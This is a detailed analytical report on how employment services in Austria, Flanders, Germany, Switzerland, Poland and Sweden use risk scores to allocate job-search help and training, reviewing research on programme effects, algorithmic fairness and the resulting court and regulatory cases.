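The Flemish employment service contacts people at high risk of long-term unemployment first and offers some of them job search counselling. The economists Sebastian Ernst, Andreas Mueller and Johannes Spinnewijn found that counselling got people into work faster on average but had little effect on those at the greatest risk. STICERD, a research centre at the London School of Economics, summarises their findings in a notice titled *VOXEU Column by Johannes Spinnewijn and co-authors* (2026).

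This counts against a rule that sends the people at greatest risk to counselling first. It does not support the Austrian alternative either, since the AMS wanted to give the low segment counselling and keep the programmes for others. Ernst and his colleagues propose combining a prediction of risk with a prediction of how a person will respond, much like the rule that multiplies the programme effect by a weight for need. They also call for different kinds of support for the people who are hardest to help. An agency that adopted only the first proposal would be parking these people, because it would move counselling away from them on good evidence but put nothing in its place.

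Wood, Maes and Neels (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Active Labour Market Policies for Long‐Term Unemployed Jobseekers*, followed everyone in Flanders who was long-term unemployed between 2015 and 2022. They compared participants in several kinds of help, including job search assistance and training, with similar people who had not taken part, and found that participation improved people's chances of entering work. Because the study covers only the long-term unemployed, it can't show whether help would have worked better for other job seekers.

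The two Flemish results are compatible, because not all long-term unemployed people are among those at greatest risk, and the whole group can gain on average even if those at greatest risk gain very little. Wood and colleagues also cite a review of 106 programme estimates, in which the effects were larger for the long-term unemployed than for people who had lost their jobs more recently. But the review included few studies of the long-term unemployed and combined results from countries with very different labour markets.

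### Why the answers differ

Much of the disagreement over who gains most comes from differences in what the help does, and the same people are unlikely to gain most from every kind. Counselling and brochures mostly make people search harder or better, which is useful only if there are employers willing to hire them. A wage subsidy makes a person cheaper to hire, and a created job supplies the work itself, so both can help someone whom a better application letter would not. The Kentucky requirement added an unwelcome appointment, which people who could find work quickly were best able to avoid.

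Who appears to gain most also depends on the outcome researchers measure. Counselling that gets a well-qualified accountant into a job three weeks sooner counts as a success if they measure days out of work, but not if they measure employment three years later, when she would have had a job anyway. Measures of speed therefore tend to show larger gains for people close to work, while later measures show larger gains for people who would otherwise still be unemployed. This may explain part of the contrast between Flemish counselling and Austrian created jobs. The ranking changes again if the outcome is money saved. O'Leary, Decker and Wandner, cited by Eppel and colleagues, estimated that American states could save on benefits by offering a return-to-work bonus only to the claimants most likely to use up their entitlement. Offering the bonus to these claimants may save more money even if it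 changes their chance of work no more than anybody else's.

Some differences arise only from how researchers express the effect. In Austria, for example, the two segments gained about equally from training in relative terms, but not in percentage points.

"High risk" also covers very different people. In the German experiment it meant a long predicted spell for someone who had just lost a job. In Austria the low segment consisted mostly of people who had already been out of work for more than a year, and the counselling trial was limited to people who had been out of work for two years and had at least two further obstacles. The benefit of light help may rise with risk at first, because people with good prospects don't need it, and then fall among people whose problems it cannot address. The German and Flemish results would fit this pattern, but it is still a guess, because no single study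 has tested the same kind of help at every level of risk in the same place.

Differences in study design do not fully explain the conflicting results. The German and Kentucky studies both used random assignment, which rules out the hidden differences in motivation that could distort the Austrian matching, yet their results for high-risk people conflict. Random assignment makes each result more reliable for the programme tested, but it does not show that the result applies to other programmes.

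All the comparisons of individuals also leave out displacement, which occurs when a client takes a job that another job seeker would have got. Altmann and colleagues cite a French experiment by Crépon and colleagues in which a placement programme reduced employment among job seekers who were not in it, mostly where unemployment was high. The Austrian comparison of offices captures some of this displacement. Nobody has shown whether helping one segment causes more displacement than helping another, so displacement weakens every estimate here without clearly changing their order.

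### Whether caseworkers can tell who will gain

Even if risk is an unreliable guide to effects, the evidence is mostly discouraging about relying instead on caseworkers, who know the clients. Eppel and colleagues summarise a 2007 study by Lechner and Smith that compared the programmes Swiss caseworkers chose for their clients with those a lottery or a statistical rule would have chosen. The rule used estimates of how much each client would gain from each programme. The caseworkers' choices led to about the same employment rate as the lottery would have, and the statistical rule would have led to a significantly higher one.

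The Swiss caseworkers may have chosen carefully but with other aims, such as respecting a client's wishes, being fair or filling a course that was about to start, none of which would show up in employment rates. The result for the statistical rule is an estimate of what would have happened if offices had followed it, and it depends on the estimated effects being right. But if the Austrian caseworkers were no better than the Swiss at finding the people who gain most, there is less reason to worry that extra places in the medium segment would have gone to people who gain less than the existing participants did.

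Ernst, Mueller and Spinnewijn (2024), in *Risk scores for long-term unemployment and the assignment to job search counseling*, compared the ways people in Flanders entered counselling. The algorithm assigned only a small fraction of them. Others chose it themselves or were selected by a counsellor. The counsellors seemed to have useful information about people's chances of finding work beyond what the risk score contained.

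However, this is knowledge of job seekers' prospects, which is also what someone needs to cream. The finding does not show that counsellors can tell how much the counselling would help.

Giving caseworkers information to help them choose programmes has not been enough to change their choices. In a large Swiss experiment by Behncke, Frölich and Lechner, some caseworkers had access to a statistical system that supported the choice of programmes, but their choices did not change significantly. The researchers concluded that caseworkers would follow such a system only if they had strong incentives or were compelled to. In a field experiment by Bolhaar, Ketel and van der Klaauw, welfare caseworkers in Amsterdam differed widely in the programmes they assigned, and they did not move towards the more effective ones even after learning which those were.

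The caseworkers may have had good reasons to distrust the advice. A course estimated to work for people with a certain record may not work for a particular client, and the caseworker has to explain her choice to that client. Requiring staff to follow the estimates would therefore make sense only if the service had tested them on its current programmes and clients. Without such a test, the estimates might lead to worse choices than the caseworkers' own, which were about as good as random assignment.

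## Rebuilt models and simulations: errors and alternative objectives

Testing an allocation rule in working offices takes years, and the clients who get less help bear the risk. Researchers have therefore done much of their testing on old records, where they already know how long each person stayed out of work and can count how often a score would have been wrong. They can also estimate the results of assigning past clients to programmes under a different objective, but this takes stronger assumptions because nobody saw how those clients would have done in the other programmes.

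### Young job seekers in Vienna

In *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling: The AMAS Case* (2025), Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues rebuilt the version of AMAS for young adults from its published coefficients. They applied it to 678 people under 25 who had registered as unemployed in Vienna in 2014 and taken part in a survey. Because AMAS never put this age group in the low segment, the model only had to separate the high segment from the medium one.

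The researchers set aside 30 percent of the sample, about 200 people, to test the model.

| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Of everyone, those in the high segment who found work and those in the medium segment who did not | 67 percent |
| Precision | Of those in the high segment, the share who found work | 50 percent |
| Recall | Of those who found work, the share in the high segment | 15 percent |
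| False positive rate | Of those who did not find work, the share in the high segment | 7 percent |

The model therefore misclassified about a third of these young people, and Achterhold and colleagues conclude that it was not good enough for practical use. However, most of those misclassified were people in the medium segment who found work. AMAS might have put such a person's chance of finding work at 60 percent, so their getting a job is weak evidence that the forecast was wrong. These people would also have kept their access to programmes, so the mistake would have cost the AMS money without depriving them of help.

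AMAS gave everyone in the high segment at least a 66 percent chance of finding work. Its documentation reported that 73 percent of such people did, but in Vienna only half did. The AMS would have wrongly left the other half with a light service. Putting the whole sample in the medium segment would have been just as accurate.

### Why the model favoured young women

The model made this mistake mostly with women. The published figures imply that about 39 percent of the women in the test group found work within the seven months, compared with 30 percent of the men. The model greatly exaggerated this difference, placing about 21 percent of the women in the high segment and less than 2 percent of the men. Among people who did not find work, the false positive rate was 19 percentage points higher for women.

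This seems to contradict the well-known complaint that AMAS marked women down, but critics quoted the regression from the main version, which covers people with four full years of records. The youth version adds 0.20 for women and subtracts 1.05 for care duties. If a man has a 50 percent chance of work, the main version gives a woman with the same record 47 percent, or 43 percent if she has care duties. The youth version gives her 55 percent, or 30 percent if she has care duties.

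Few people under 25 have children, so most young women got the higher score, which meant less help under the Austrian rule. The 0.20 is too small to explain the whole difference between 21 and 2 percent. Schooling may account for some of the rest, since the model also gives large bonuses for education beyond compulsory school.

These results rest on very few people, since the model put only about 20 of the 200 in the high segment and was wrong about roughly ten of them. Achterhold and colleagues report similar accuracy and precision for the full sample of 678, which makes the low precision more credible, but the size of the gender gap remains uncertain. They had to use the illustrative regression because the AMS had not released the system that counted past clients in cells. They relied on survey answers for health and counted a woman as having care duties if she had a child. Most importantly,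 a sample of people under 25 in one city cannot be used to assess errors in the low segment, which worried critics most.

The researchers also tried several ways of evening out the errors. One method, which adjusted the model's classifications separately for women and men, cut the gap in their false positive rates from 19 to 4 percentage points, but the overall false positive rate rose from 7 to 11 percent and precision fell from 50 to 38 percent. Achterhold and colleagues call the loss of performance tolerable, but men who wrongly lost access to a course as a result might disagree. The figures imply that the method narrowed the gap largely by making more mistakes about men.

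### Who gets flagged in Germany and Flanders

Kern and colleagues had far more data for their German study. They trained models to predict which unemployment spells would last more than a year, using spells that began between 2010 and 2015, then tested them on almost 90,000 spells from 2016. When the best model flagged the 10 percent of spells with the highest predicted risk, 37 percent of the flagged spells lasted more than a year, and the model found 29 percent of all such long spells. Flagging the top 25 percent found 58 percent of the long spells, but only 30 percent of the flagged spells were long.

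The model was 85 percent accurate, near the top of the range that countries report. But only about 13 percent of the spells in 2016 lasted more than a year, so flagging nobody would have been about 87 percent accurate. Accuracy is a poor measure when most people find work within the year, because most of the correct predictions are for people who were never at much risk.

The models did not use sex or nationality, but they still selected people at different rates by sex and nationality because other traits, such as work history, differ between these groups. The table shows how much more or less often the best model selected women than men, and non-Germans than Germans.

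| | Women compared with men | Non-Germans compared with Germans |
|---|---|---|
| Spell lasted more than a year | +1 point | −2 points |
| Model selects the top 10 percent by risk | +3 points | −6 points |
| Model selects the top 25 percent by risk | +7 points | −12 points |
| Model selects the middle 50 percent | −3 points | +23 points |

A German service that helped people at high risk first would reach non-Germans less often than Germans, while one that favoured the middle risk band would reach non-Germans much more often. Favouring the middle band therefore does not disadvantage every minority in every country. Kern and colleagues did not report error rates by group, so these figures do not show which group the model was wrong about more often.

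Kern and colleagues summarise a 2021 study in which Sam Desiere and Ludo Struyven compared error rates in the Flemish service's score. A false positive here is someone the model flags as high risk but who finds work within six months. They divided one group's false positive rate by another's and found that the model wrongly flagged people of migrant origin, people with disabilities and older people more often. The model was more accurate than a simple rule but also more unequal. It did not use origin directly, but it used language skills and other traits that gave much the same information.

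False positive rates can differ between groups even when the model scores everyone's risk correctly. Suppose everyone in one group has a 60 percent risk of long-term unemployment, everyone in another has a 40 percent risk, and the service flags anyone above 50 percent. It then flags everyone in the first group, including those who go on to find work, and no one in the second, so the false positive rates are 100 percent and zero.

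How much a false positive matters depends on what happens to the person as a result. In Flanders, a wrongly flagged person gets an early call from the employment service, which takes some of the service's time and may be a nuisance or a help. In Vienna, a false positive was someone whose chances the model had overrated, and the plan would have taken help away from that person. Comparing the two false positive rates without considering the targeting rules would therefore be misleading.

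### Fair scores and unequal unemployment

Zezulka and Genin simulated how unemployment would change if an employment service acted on its scores. They ran the simulation on about 32,000 people aged 24 to 55, using Swiss records from 2003, when caseworkers chose the programmes themselves. Of these people, 41.4 percent were out of work for at least another year, and the rate was 3.9 percentage points higher for women than for men.

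The simulation had four steps:

1. For each person, estimate the risk of long-term unemployment without a programme and with each of six programmes. The method combines a model of who entered which programme with a model of how people fared, and gives a sound estimate if either one is right.
2. Calculate a separate risk score from what the service knows when a person registers. Repeat this under two fairness constraints. Statistical parity asks the model to flag the same share of women as of men. Equal opportunity asks it to flag the same share of the women and of the men who do become long-term unemployed.
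3. Put people in a queue. The Flemish-style queue starts with the highest risk. The Austrian-style queue starts with people between the 30th and 70th percentiles of risk and puts everyone else behind them in random order.
4. Work down the queue until the places run out, giving each person either a random programme or the one with the best estimated effect that still has room.

Zezulka and Genin repeated the exercise with up to five times as many places. The table shows the long-term unemployment rate in percent and, in brackets, the gap between women and men in percentage points.

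| Rule | Actual number of places | Five times as many |
|---|---|---|
| What happened in 2003 | 41.4 (3.9) | |
| Highest risk first, random programme | 40.0 (3.6) | 38.3 (2.2) |
| Highest risk first, best programme | 38.6 (3.2) | 34.6 (0.9) |
| The same, with equal opportunity | 38.6 (4.1) | 34.5 (3.0) |
| Middle first, best programme | 38.6 (3.4) | 34.6 (1.2) |

With the equal opportunity constraint, the gender gap was slightly wider than in the actual record. Women in these data were at higher risk, so an unconstrained score gave more of them priority for places in the best programmes. The constraint brought women's scores closer to men's, and women lost some of those places. A service that checked only whether its predictions were fair would have approved the constrained version, even though it left women worse off.

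Zezulka and Genin's tables do not support their further claim that fair scores weaken the effort to lower long-term unemployment overall. The fairness constraint changed who benefited, but the overall rate is the same with and without it at the actual number of places, and very slightly lower with it when there are five times as many.

In the simulation, choosing programmes by their estimated effects lowered long-term unemployment by about 1.5 points compared with choosing at random, and it narrowed the gender gap. The gap between Swiss citizens and others fell more, from 15.8 points in the actual data to 9.5. But the simulation always ordered people by risk and used the estimated effects only to pick a programme, so it did not test a queue that puts people with the largest estimated effects first.

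The simulation was also a limited test of whether to serve high-risk or middle-risk job seekers first. Vocational training, computer courses and language courses had the largest estimated effects, but together they had places for only about one person in 20. With so few good places, even quite different priority orders could not change the overall rate much. The result is still evidence against the claim that serving the middle first is more efficient, since doing so brought no improvement even with five times as many places.

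### Giving extra weight to people with poor prospects

Körtner and Bach (2026), in *Inequality-Averse Outcome-Based Matching*, skip the risk score and build the concern for need into the objective. They use the same Swiss data, but measure success in months of work after the programme starts. If m is the number of months a person can expect under the option they are given, the service chooses the assignment that makes the sum of

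m^(1 − ε) / (1 − ε)

over all job seekers as large as possible, within the number of places in each programme. The number ε is zero or more and sets how much the service cares about inequality. At ε = 0 the formula simply adds up months of work. At ε = 1 it would divide by zero, so the service adds up the logarithms of m instead.

In effect, an extra month of work has a weight of 1 / m^ε for someone who can already expect m months. It counts twice as much for someone who can expect 4 months as for someone who can expect 16 when ε is 0.5, and four times as much when ε is 1. Suppose one place is left on a course that would give the first person one more month of work and the second person one and a half. The second person gets the place when ε is 0, and the first gets it when ε is 0.5 or more. If the course would do nothing for the first person, they would not get the place at any value of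 ε, but they might under Rambjer's formula.

The table shows the estimated gain in months of work, compared with giving nobody a programme. Each quarter contains people who would have similar prospects without help.

| | Worst-off quarter | Second | Third | Best-off quarter | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0 | 1.91 | 1.02 | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.90 |
| ε = 0.5 | 2.27 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.89 |
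| ε = 1 | 2.48 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.85 |

Raising ε from 0 to 1 reduces time in work by an average of 0.05 months per person, or about a day and a half, but gives the worst-off quarter an extra 17 days. At ε = 0.5, the average loss is only about 0.01 months, and fewer than 8 percent of the worst-off quarter get a different assignment.

Giving priority to people with the worst prospects sacrifices few total months of work because they gained most from some of the programmes. Körtner and Bach estimate that vocational training added 6.4 months of work for the worst-off quarter and nothing for the best-off quarter. Even a service that aimed only to maximise total months would therefore give the worst-off quarter over half of the gains. Körtner and Bach also varied the pattern of effects artificially and found that this priority sacrifices more months when people with better prospects gain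 more. Austrian training from outside providers, which WIFO found worked better for the medium segment, could be such a case.

The rule can also conflict with another idea of fairness, that a policy should benefit each group equally. At ε = 0, foreigners without a Swiss national language as their mother tongue gain 1.09 months on average and everyone else gains 0.84. At ε = 1, the figures are 1.47 and 0.64. The gains become less equal, but employment becomes more equal because the foreigners started with worse prospects. A ministry has to choose between these goals before it can judge whether the rule is fair.

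### When people come back

These simulations follow one group of clients once, but many people register as unemployed repeatedly. Help they get in one spell can change their skills and record in the next. Simone Kopeinik, Sebastian Scher and two colleagues built a simulation of this process in 2023. According to Zezulka and Genin, it models how targeted help affects job seekers' skills over the long run, including the feedback from one round to the next.

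Suppose a service gives a course to a woman with middling prospects and nothing to a man with poor ones. If the course works and both return to the register a few years later, she has more skills and a better work history. He has a longer gap in his record and an even lower score, so he is again unlikely to get a course. The difference in their prospects can grow even though the score is accurate for both of them each time. The results of simulating this loop depend heavily on the assumptions about how much skill a course adds and how quickly people lose skills while out of work.

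The record of help can affect the score in another way. The youth version of AMAS subtracts 0.31 for a past training programme and 0.48 for a past support programme. A person with a 50 percent chance would drop to 38 percent after a support programme, unless the programme had improved something else in their record. Someone could therefore move from the high segment to the medium one and regain access to help. In the versions for older adults, a similar deduction could push someone into the low segment.

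Zezulka and Genin left feedback out of their simulation. They argue that it should be small because far more people are in work than out of it, so the service's decisions change the pool of potential clients only slowly. But the same people often return, which weakens this argument. The German records that Kern and colleagues used contain more than two spells for every person who was unemployed at any time in those seven years.

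### Better predictions or more interviews

A service with money to spare could improve its score or use it to reach more people. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, compare the two. They imagine a service that wants to find the people who will be out of work longest and can afford to interview a certain share of its clients. It interviews those with the highest predicted risk, and its success is

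value = share of the worst-off people whom it interviews

They calculate the ratio of the value added by a small increase in interviews to the value added by a small improvement in the score. If the ratio is 2, the service should expand interviews as long as this costs less than twice as much as improving the score.

In their mathematical model, a better score helps most when the service has almost no ability to predict or when its predictions are nearly perfect. Most services are in between. The researchers' German model explained about 15 percent of the variation in how long people were unemployed. Interviewing 10 percent of clients would have reached 28 percent of those who stayed out of work for more than a year, and interviewing 25 percent would have reached 56 percent. Reaching three-quarters of them would have meant interviewing about 40 percent of clients, although only about 15 percent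 of clients were in that group.

From that starting point, adding interviews generally did more good than an equally large improvement in prediction. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues also found that replacing their complex model with a simple decision tree that fits on one sheet of paper reduced the value by only 1 to 8 percent. A service could make up the difference with some extra interviews, and its caseworkers could explain the tree to clients.

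But the measure doesn't capture whether the service helps the people it finds. A service that interviewed every client and offered them nothing would score 100 percent. The measure also leaves out the burden on people whom the service calls in unnecessarily. The findings are useful for deciding how many early interviews to hold, but much less so for deciding who gets training places, which cost thousands of euros and help some people more than others.

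### Choosing the objective first

Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues (2026), in *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, treat the number of places, the data and the size of the benefit as choices a planner can make together. For each combination, they calculate the best result any targeting rule could achieve, then look for the one that achieves the most within the budget.

In German data, nearly all the benefit of prediction came from people's past dealings with the employment agency. Schooling, job history and other information added little. When the researchers assumed that each new group of data cost as much as expanding capacity by five percentage points, the best plan was to obtain the most useful data first and then spend on reaching more people. That cost is illustrative, and a service could substitute its own figures. Before paying to link another register, it could check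 whether a rule based on past unemployment works nearly as well without it.

The paper's other example, a cash transfer programme in Ethiopia, shows how much the best plan depends on the objective. The planner can pay for surveys that identify poor households or for transfers to more households. If the aim is to reach as many households below the poverty line as possible, the best plan expands both together. If transfers to poorer households count for more, much of the early budget should go to surveys. This second objective uses the same kind of formula as Körtner and Bach's, with the equivalent of ε set at 3. A little extra money therefore counts eight times as much for a household that consumes half as much as another.

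An employment service that gives strong priority to people with poor prospects might therefore have more reason to pay for good data than one that only counts how many people at risk it reaches. Nobody has yet run this comparison for training places. The comparison would require estimates of how much each client gains from training, which the German example does not include.

The Ethiopian analysis also compared large transfers to a few households with small transfers to many. With the number of surveys fixed, giving larger sums to fewer people worked best at low budgets. Employment services face a similar choice between long courses for a few clients and short workshops for many. Improving the risk score or adding places does not determine which option is better.

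### Past assignments and future reactions

The Swiss estimates are based on the programmes that caseworkers chose in 2003. The two pairs of researchers assume that the records contain every factor that influenced both who got a programme and how that person fared. The records are unusually rich and include the caseworker's rating of each client's employability. But as in the Austrian matching study, unrecorded motivation could inflate the estimates, including the 11-point effect of computer courses. If it did, a new rule that sent less motivated people to these courses would achieve less than the simulation predicts.

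Choosing the best programme for each person also biases the estimated gains upward. Suppose two courses would help a client equally, but chance errors in the data make one look better. The simulation picks that one and counts its inflated estimate as a gain. Körtner and Bach acknowledge that they use the same estimates to assign people and to judge the results, and that their margins of error leave out some of the uncertainty. The comparison between rules is probably more reliable than the estimated size of any one rule's gain, since the same problem affects all the rules that choose by estimated effect.

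The simulations with five times as many places also assume that each course would work as well as before. A service might struggle to find enough good teachers, and five times as many graduates of a computer course would compete for the same office jobs.

Old records also cannot show how staff would react to a new rule. Zezulka and Genin treat random and best-programme assignment as the lower and upper limits of what caseworkers would achieve with a risk score. These limits cover how well caseworkers match clients to programmes, but not whether they follow the queue. Caseworkers in the Fribourg pilot did the opposite of what their scores were meant to encourage. Job seekers react too. Some Polish clients learned which answers to give, and some Kentucky claimants left benefit before their first workshop.

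Zezulka and Genin recommend designing a new policy so that researchers can evaluate it once it is running, for example by assigning some places at random. A service could limit random assignment to clients close to the cut-off, whose scores give little reason to prefer one to another. The service would then learn how much the programme helps those people under the new rule, with real caseworkers and real clients.

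## Courts and regulators: what the legal cases tested

A court ruling helped end the Polish profiling system, a regulator stopped the Austrian one before it started, and Sweden's privacy authority is investigating a third. All three cases are mainly about data protection law, which limits what an agency may do with people's data and how far it may leave decisions to a computer. An agency can comply with that law and still give its programmes to the wrong people.

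### The Austrian ban

In August 2020, the Austrian data protection authority banned AMAS with effect from 1 January 2021, unless the system had a suitable legal basis by then. The AMS had planned to make AMAS compulsory for caseworkers on the same day. *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023), a judgment of Austria's Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof), summarises the authority's two main objections.

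One of the authority's objections was that the statute governing the AMS set out its tasks and the data it could use, but did not mention profiling. The authority thought the statute had to mention it, because a score adds information that the original data do not contain. For example, the AMS may know that a woman is 48 and has a bad back, but an estimate that she has a 22 percent chance of finding lasting work is new information.

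The authority also relied on Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation. This article generally forbids decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. AMS guidelines gave caseworkers the final say, but the authority did not consider these internal rules binding on the AMS and could not rule out that some caseworkers would simply accept the score.

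The Federal Administrative Court overturned the ban in December 2020. It held that the AMS was entitled to assess people's chances using the data listed in the statute, whether or not a computer weighed the data. It also read Article 22 as covering only decisions made without any human involvement, and said that the risk of caseworkers routinely accepting the score was outside the scope of the case. The AMS could not use the system after the ruling because it had deleted everything that autumn to comply with the ban.

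### When a score counts as a decision

The data protection authority appealed. Before ruling, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof waited for the European Court of Justice to decide a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sells scores to banks. Banks almost always refused loans to applicants with poor scores. The European court held in December 2023 that producing such a score is itself an automated decision if the bank's choice depends heavily on it. Otherwise the credit agency could avoid the rules by saying it only prepared the decision, while the bank could not explain how the score came about.

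Two weeks later the Verwaltungsgerichtshof applied this reasoning to AMAS. Calculating the score was already an automated decision if the score largely determined a client's segment and the segment seriously affected the client, even if a caseworker had the formal right to decide. The AMS would then need a legal provision that allowed such decisions and protected the people affected, and the court found none in the AMS statute. Training and guidelines might show that the segment did not depend on the score alone, but the score could still be decisive. The lower court had not established what else caseworkers would consider or how much it would count, so the Verwaltungsgerichtshof sent the case back.

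The court did, however, accept that the AMS had a sufficient legal basis for its calculations. It treated the agency's counselling and programmes as services, not as an exercise of state power, so Austria's stricter rule for public authorities did not apply. The GDPR required the law to describe the public task clearly but not to name each calculation, and the AMS statute met this standard.

The court came closest to examining the system's objective in this part of the judgment. It considered a person's chances of work obviously relevant to efficient job placement. It also found a substantial public interest in getting job seekers into work, partly because this involved using state support efficiently. It saw no sign that the data processing was disproportionate to these aims, which nobody had disputed.

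That reasonably answers whether the AMS may estimate someone's chances at all. But the AMS had told the court that it would use AMAS only to target support and programmes, not for job placement. The score's relevance to that purpose is much less obvious, since WIFO's estimates suggest that people with low chances gained at least as much from most of the programmes as the middle group did. Those estimates came out after the judgment, and the parties had not raised the issue.

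The AMS statute would have given them some basis for raising it. The statute requires the AMS to use money economically and to ensure that groups at particular risk of unemployment are offered suitable support. A court could have considered whether the plan for the low segment met both requirements. But an individual client would have found it hard to bring such a case, because the statute gives nobody a legal claim to a particular programme.

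### Whether caseworkers would really decide

The Federal Administrative Court ruled for the AMS again on 1 September 2025. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, a trade press report, the court found that caseworkers had a substantial role. They had to interview the client before making an assessment, and were authorised or even required to depart from the score when they disagreed with it. They could see an explanation of each result and ask a colleague in their regional office to check whether it was plausible. The software could not overwrite their corrections, and the AMS could monitor how often caseworkers corrected the score and intervene if they routinely accepted it.

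The data protection authority had cited expert reports that people tend to follow a computer's recommendations. The court found no indication that caseworkers would treat the score as decisive, given the guidelines and controls.

This is weaker evidence than a record of what caseworkers did once the system was compulsory, but no such record existed. Polish staff could also correct the computer but rarely did. The Austrian safeguards were better in one important respect. The AMS planned to look for staff who made too few corrections, while the Polish software reminded staff that it was recording their corrections.

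The AMS could have used its own figures to test how much the score influenced caseworkers, since its early forecasts had differed from their judgements in about a quarter of cases. If caseworkers who saw the score first had corrected only 3 percent of segments, the score would probably have been influencing them heavily. A correction rate closer to 25 percent would have supported the court's view.

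Neither result would have shown whether the AMS was right to spend less on the low segment. PPC Land reports from the court documents that people in this segment could use 90 to 95 percent of support measures but not expensive specialist training. Even this restriction can be significant, because a few expensive courses can take up a large part of a budget. The court's reasoning, as reported, addresses who assigned people to the segment but not whether the restriction made sense. Writing before the ruling, Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco (2025) similarly centre their legal analysis of AMAS on Article 22 and discuss risks to data protection, transparency and procedural fairness.

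Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025), an entry in an EU agency's database, notes that the court did not allow an ordinary appeal, although the data protection authority could still try an extraordinary one. It adds that the decision supports continued use of AMAS, but the AMS no longer had a system to use and did not plan to revive it. VOL.AT quotes Johannes Kopf of the AMS, who valued the innovation at about 2.5 million euros and said that one would probably use AI today instead of the old regressions. He said the AMS was continuing its own research. If the AMS builds a successor, the litigation offers useful guidance on involving caseworkers but almost none on which clients to favour.

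### Poland's missing statute

The Polish case concerned the use of a ministerial regulation to specify which personal data employment offices could collect for profiling. The country's human rights commissioner challenged the profiling provisions, and the Constitutional Tribunal ruled in June 2018 that parliament had to specify the data in a statute. The Polish constitution allows the state to demand information about people only on the basis of a statute.

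The ministry could change what staff asked about a person's health or family without a vote in parliament, which was a real defect. But the government could have corrected it by moving the list of data into the statute, and then kept the same 24 questions, points and exclusion of profile III. AMAS would probably have passed this test, because the Austrian statute already listed the data the AMS could use.

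The Tribunal gave parliament 12 months to act, which forced the government to either repair the system or drop it. By then the state audit office had criticised profiling, and many of the offices that used it had a low opinion of it. The government repealed it in 2019. The ruling therefore explains the timing of the repeal better than the decision not to fix the statute.

The Polish ministry might have found an Article 22 challenge harder to survive than the AMS did, because in Poland the profile itself determined what help a person could get. The ministry could have replied that caseworkers often influenced the answers, but this would have undermined its claim that the system was objective.

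### Sweden's investigation

The Swedish privacy authority, IMY, announced in November 2026 that it would examine the statistical tool that helps decide who enters Rusta och matcha, the scheme that pays private providers more for clients further from work. Kollega's *IMY granskar Arbetsförmedlingens AI-profilering* (2026), an article in a trade union magazine, lists five questions for the investigation:

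- whether the use of the tool is lawful;
- whether it is necessary;
- how the tool works;
- whether it makes automated decisions;
- whether job seekers have been told how the service uses their data.

IMY acted after tips from the public and the press, and planned to begin its investigation on 24 November by sending six people to a full-day meeting with the employment service. According to Kollega, the newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported that job seekers do not learn that the tool has profiled them, that its accuracy is poor, that caseworkers do not know how it works and that lawyers have resigned in protest. The tool uses country of birth, disability, sex, age and education, among other things. *IMY granskar Arbetsförmedlingens AI* (Lund, 2026) adds that *Aftonbladet* reported claims of discrimination. These are allegations that the investigation may or may not confirm.

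In a statement quoted by Lund, IMY's Linn Sandmark stresses that job seekers need to understand what happens to their data when AI affects matters as important as starting a job or a course. A clear explanation would help a woman who wants to know why she was turned down, but it would not tell her whether people with her score benefit less from the scheme than those who were admitted.

IMY could come closer to examining the tool's objective by asking whether the profiling is necessary. If caseworkers choose equally well without the tool, the employment service will find it hard to justify profiling people by country of birth and disability. The answer depends on how IMY judges those choices. If it measures how accurately the tool predicts who finds work, it will accept the service's choice of what to predict. The service will need evidence of the scheme's effects if IMY instead asks whether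 the tool gives places to people who benefit from them. A data protection inspection is more likely to consider only predictive accuracy.

An investigation can affect whether an agency keeps using a model, even if it never examines the model's objective. Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model* reports that Sweden's social insurance agency stopped using a model for detecting benefit fraud after journalists and IMY investigated it.

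### What the EU's AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets extra duties for uses of AI that it classes as high-risk. The employment entry on its high-risk list covers recruitment and the management of workers, which fits software used by employers better than software used by employment services. A separate entry covers systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential public benefits and services, or to grant, reduce or withdraw them. The preamble mentions social services for people who have lost their jobs. A score that controls access to training or a subsidised job therefore probably counts as high-risk, although an agency could argue that an optional course is not an essential service.

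The Act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work, but not systems that profile people, so the agency could not gain an exemption by calling the score a second opinion.

Some older systems might fall outside the Act for a different reason. Its definition of AI excludes software that only applies rules written by people, such as the Polish scoring sheet. The European Commission's 2025 guidance also excludes very simple predictions, such as those based on historical averages. AMAS scores were averages of this kind, so the AMS could have argued that the system was not AI, although the concern about the low segment would have remained the same.

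The developer of a high-risk system must manage risks to people's rights, check the data for bias, achieve suitable accuracy and make human oversight possible. A public agency that uses the system must register it, inform the people affected and assess its effect on their fundamental rights before first using it. People can ask for an explanation of the system's role in a decision that seriously affects them.

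None of these duties requires evidence that the predicted outcome is the right basis for allocating help. The rules on technical documentation come closest, since the developer must record the main design choices, the reasons for them and what the system is "designed to optimise for". The AMS would have had to record that it predicted three months' work within seven months, and why, but not to show that people with middling scores gained most from its programmes. The assessment of fundamental rights would have been a natural place to discuss what people in the low segment could lose, but the Act does not require an agency to estimate programme effects for that assessment.

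The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move the date to 2 December 2027 for systems of this kind. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make systems they already use comply, unless they change the design significantly before then. The Swedish tool could therefore run for several more years before these duties apply to it, although the GDPR already applies.

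### Where a court could examine the objective

EU equal treatment law, which covers access to vocational training, may be a better way to challenge an algorithm's objective than the GDPR or the AI Act. If an apparently neutral rule puts people with disabilities at a particular disadvantage, for example, the agency has to show that the rule serves a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way of achieving it. An agency that defends its rule as efficient would have to give reasons for that claim. Courts allow governments considerable latitude in employment policy, so they might accept weaker evidence than an economist would.

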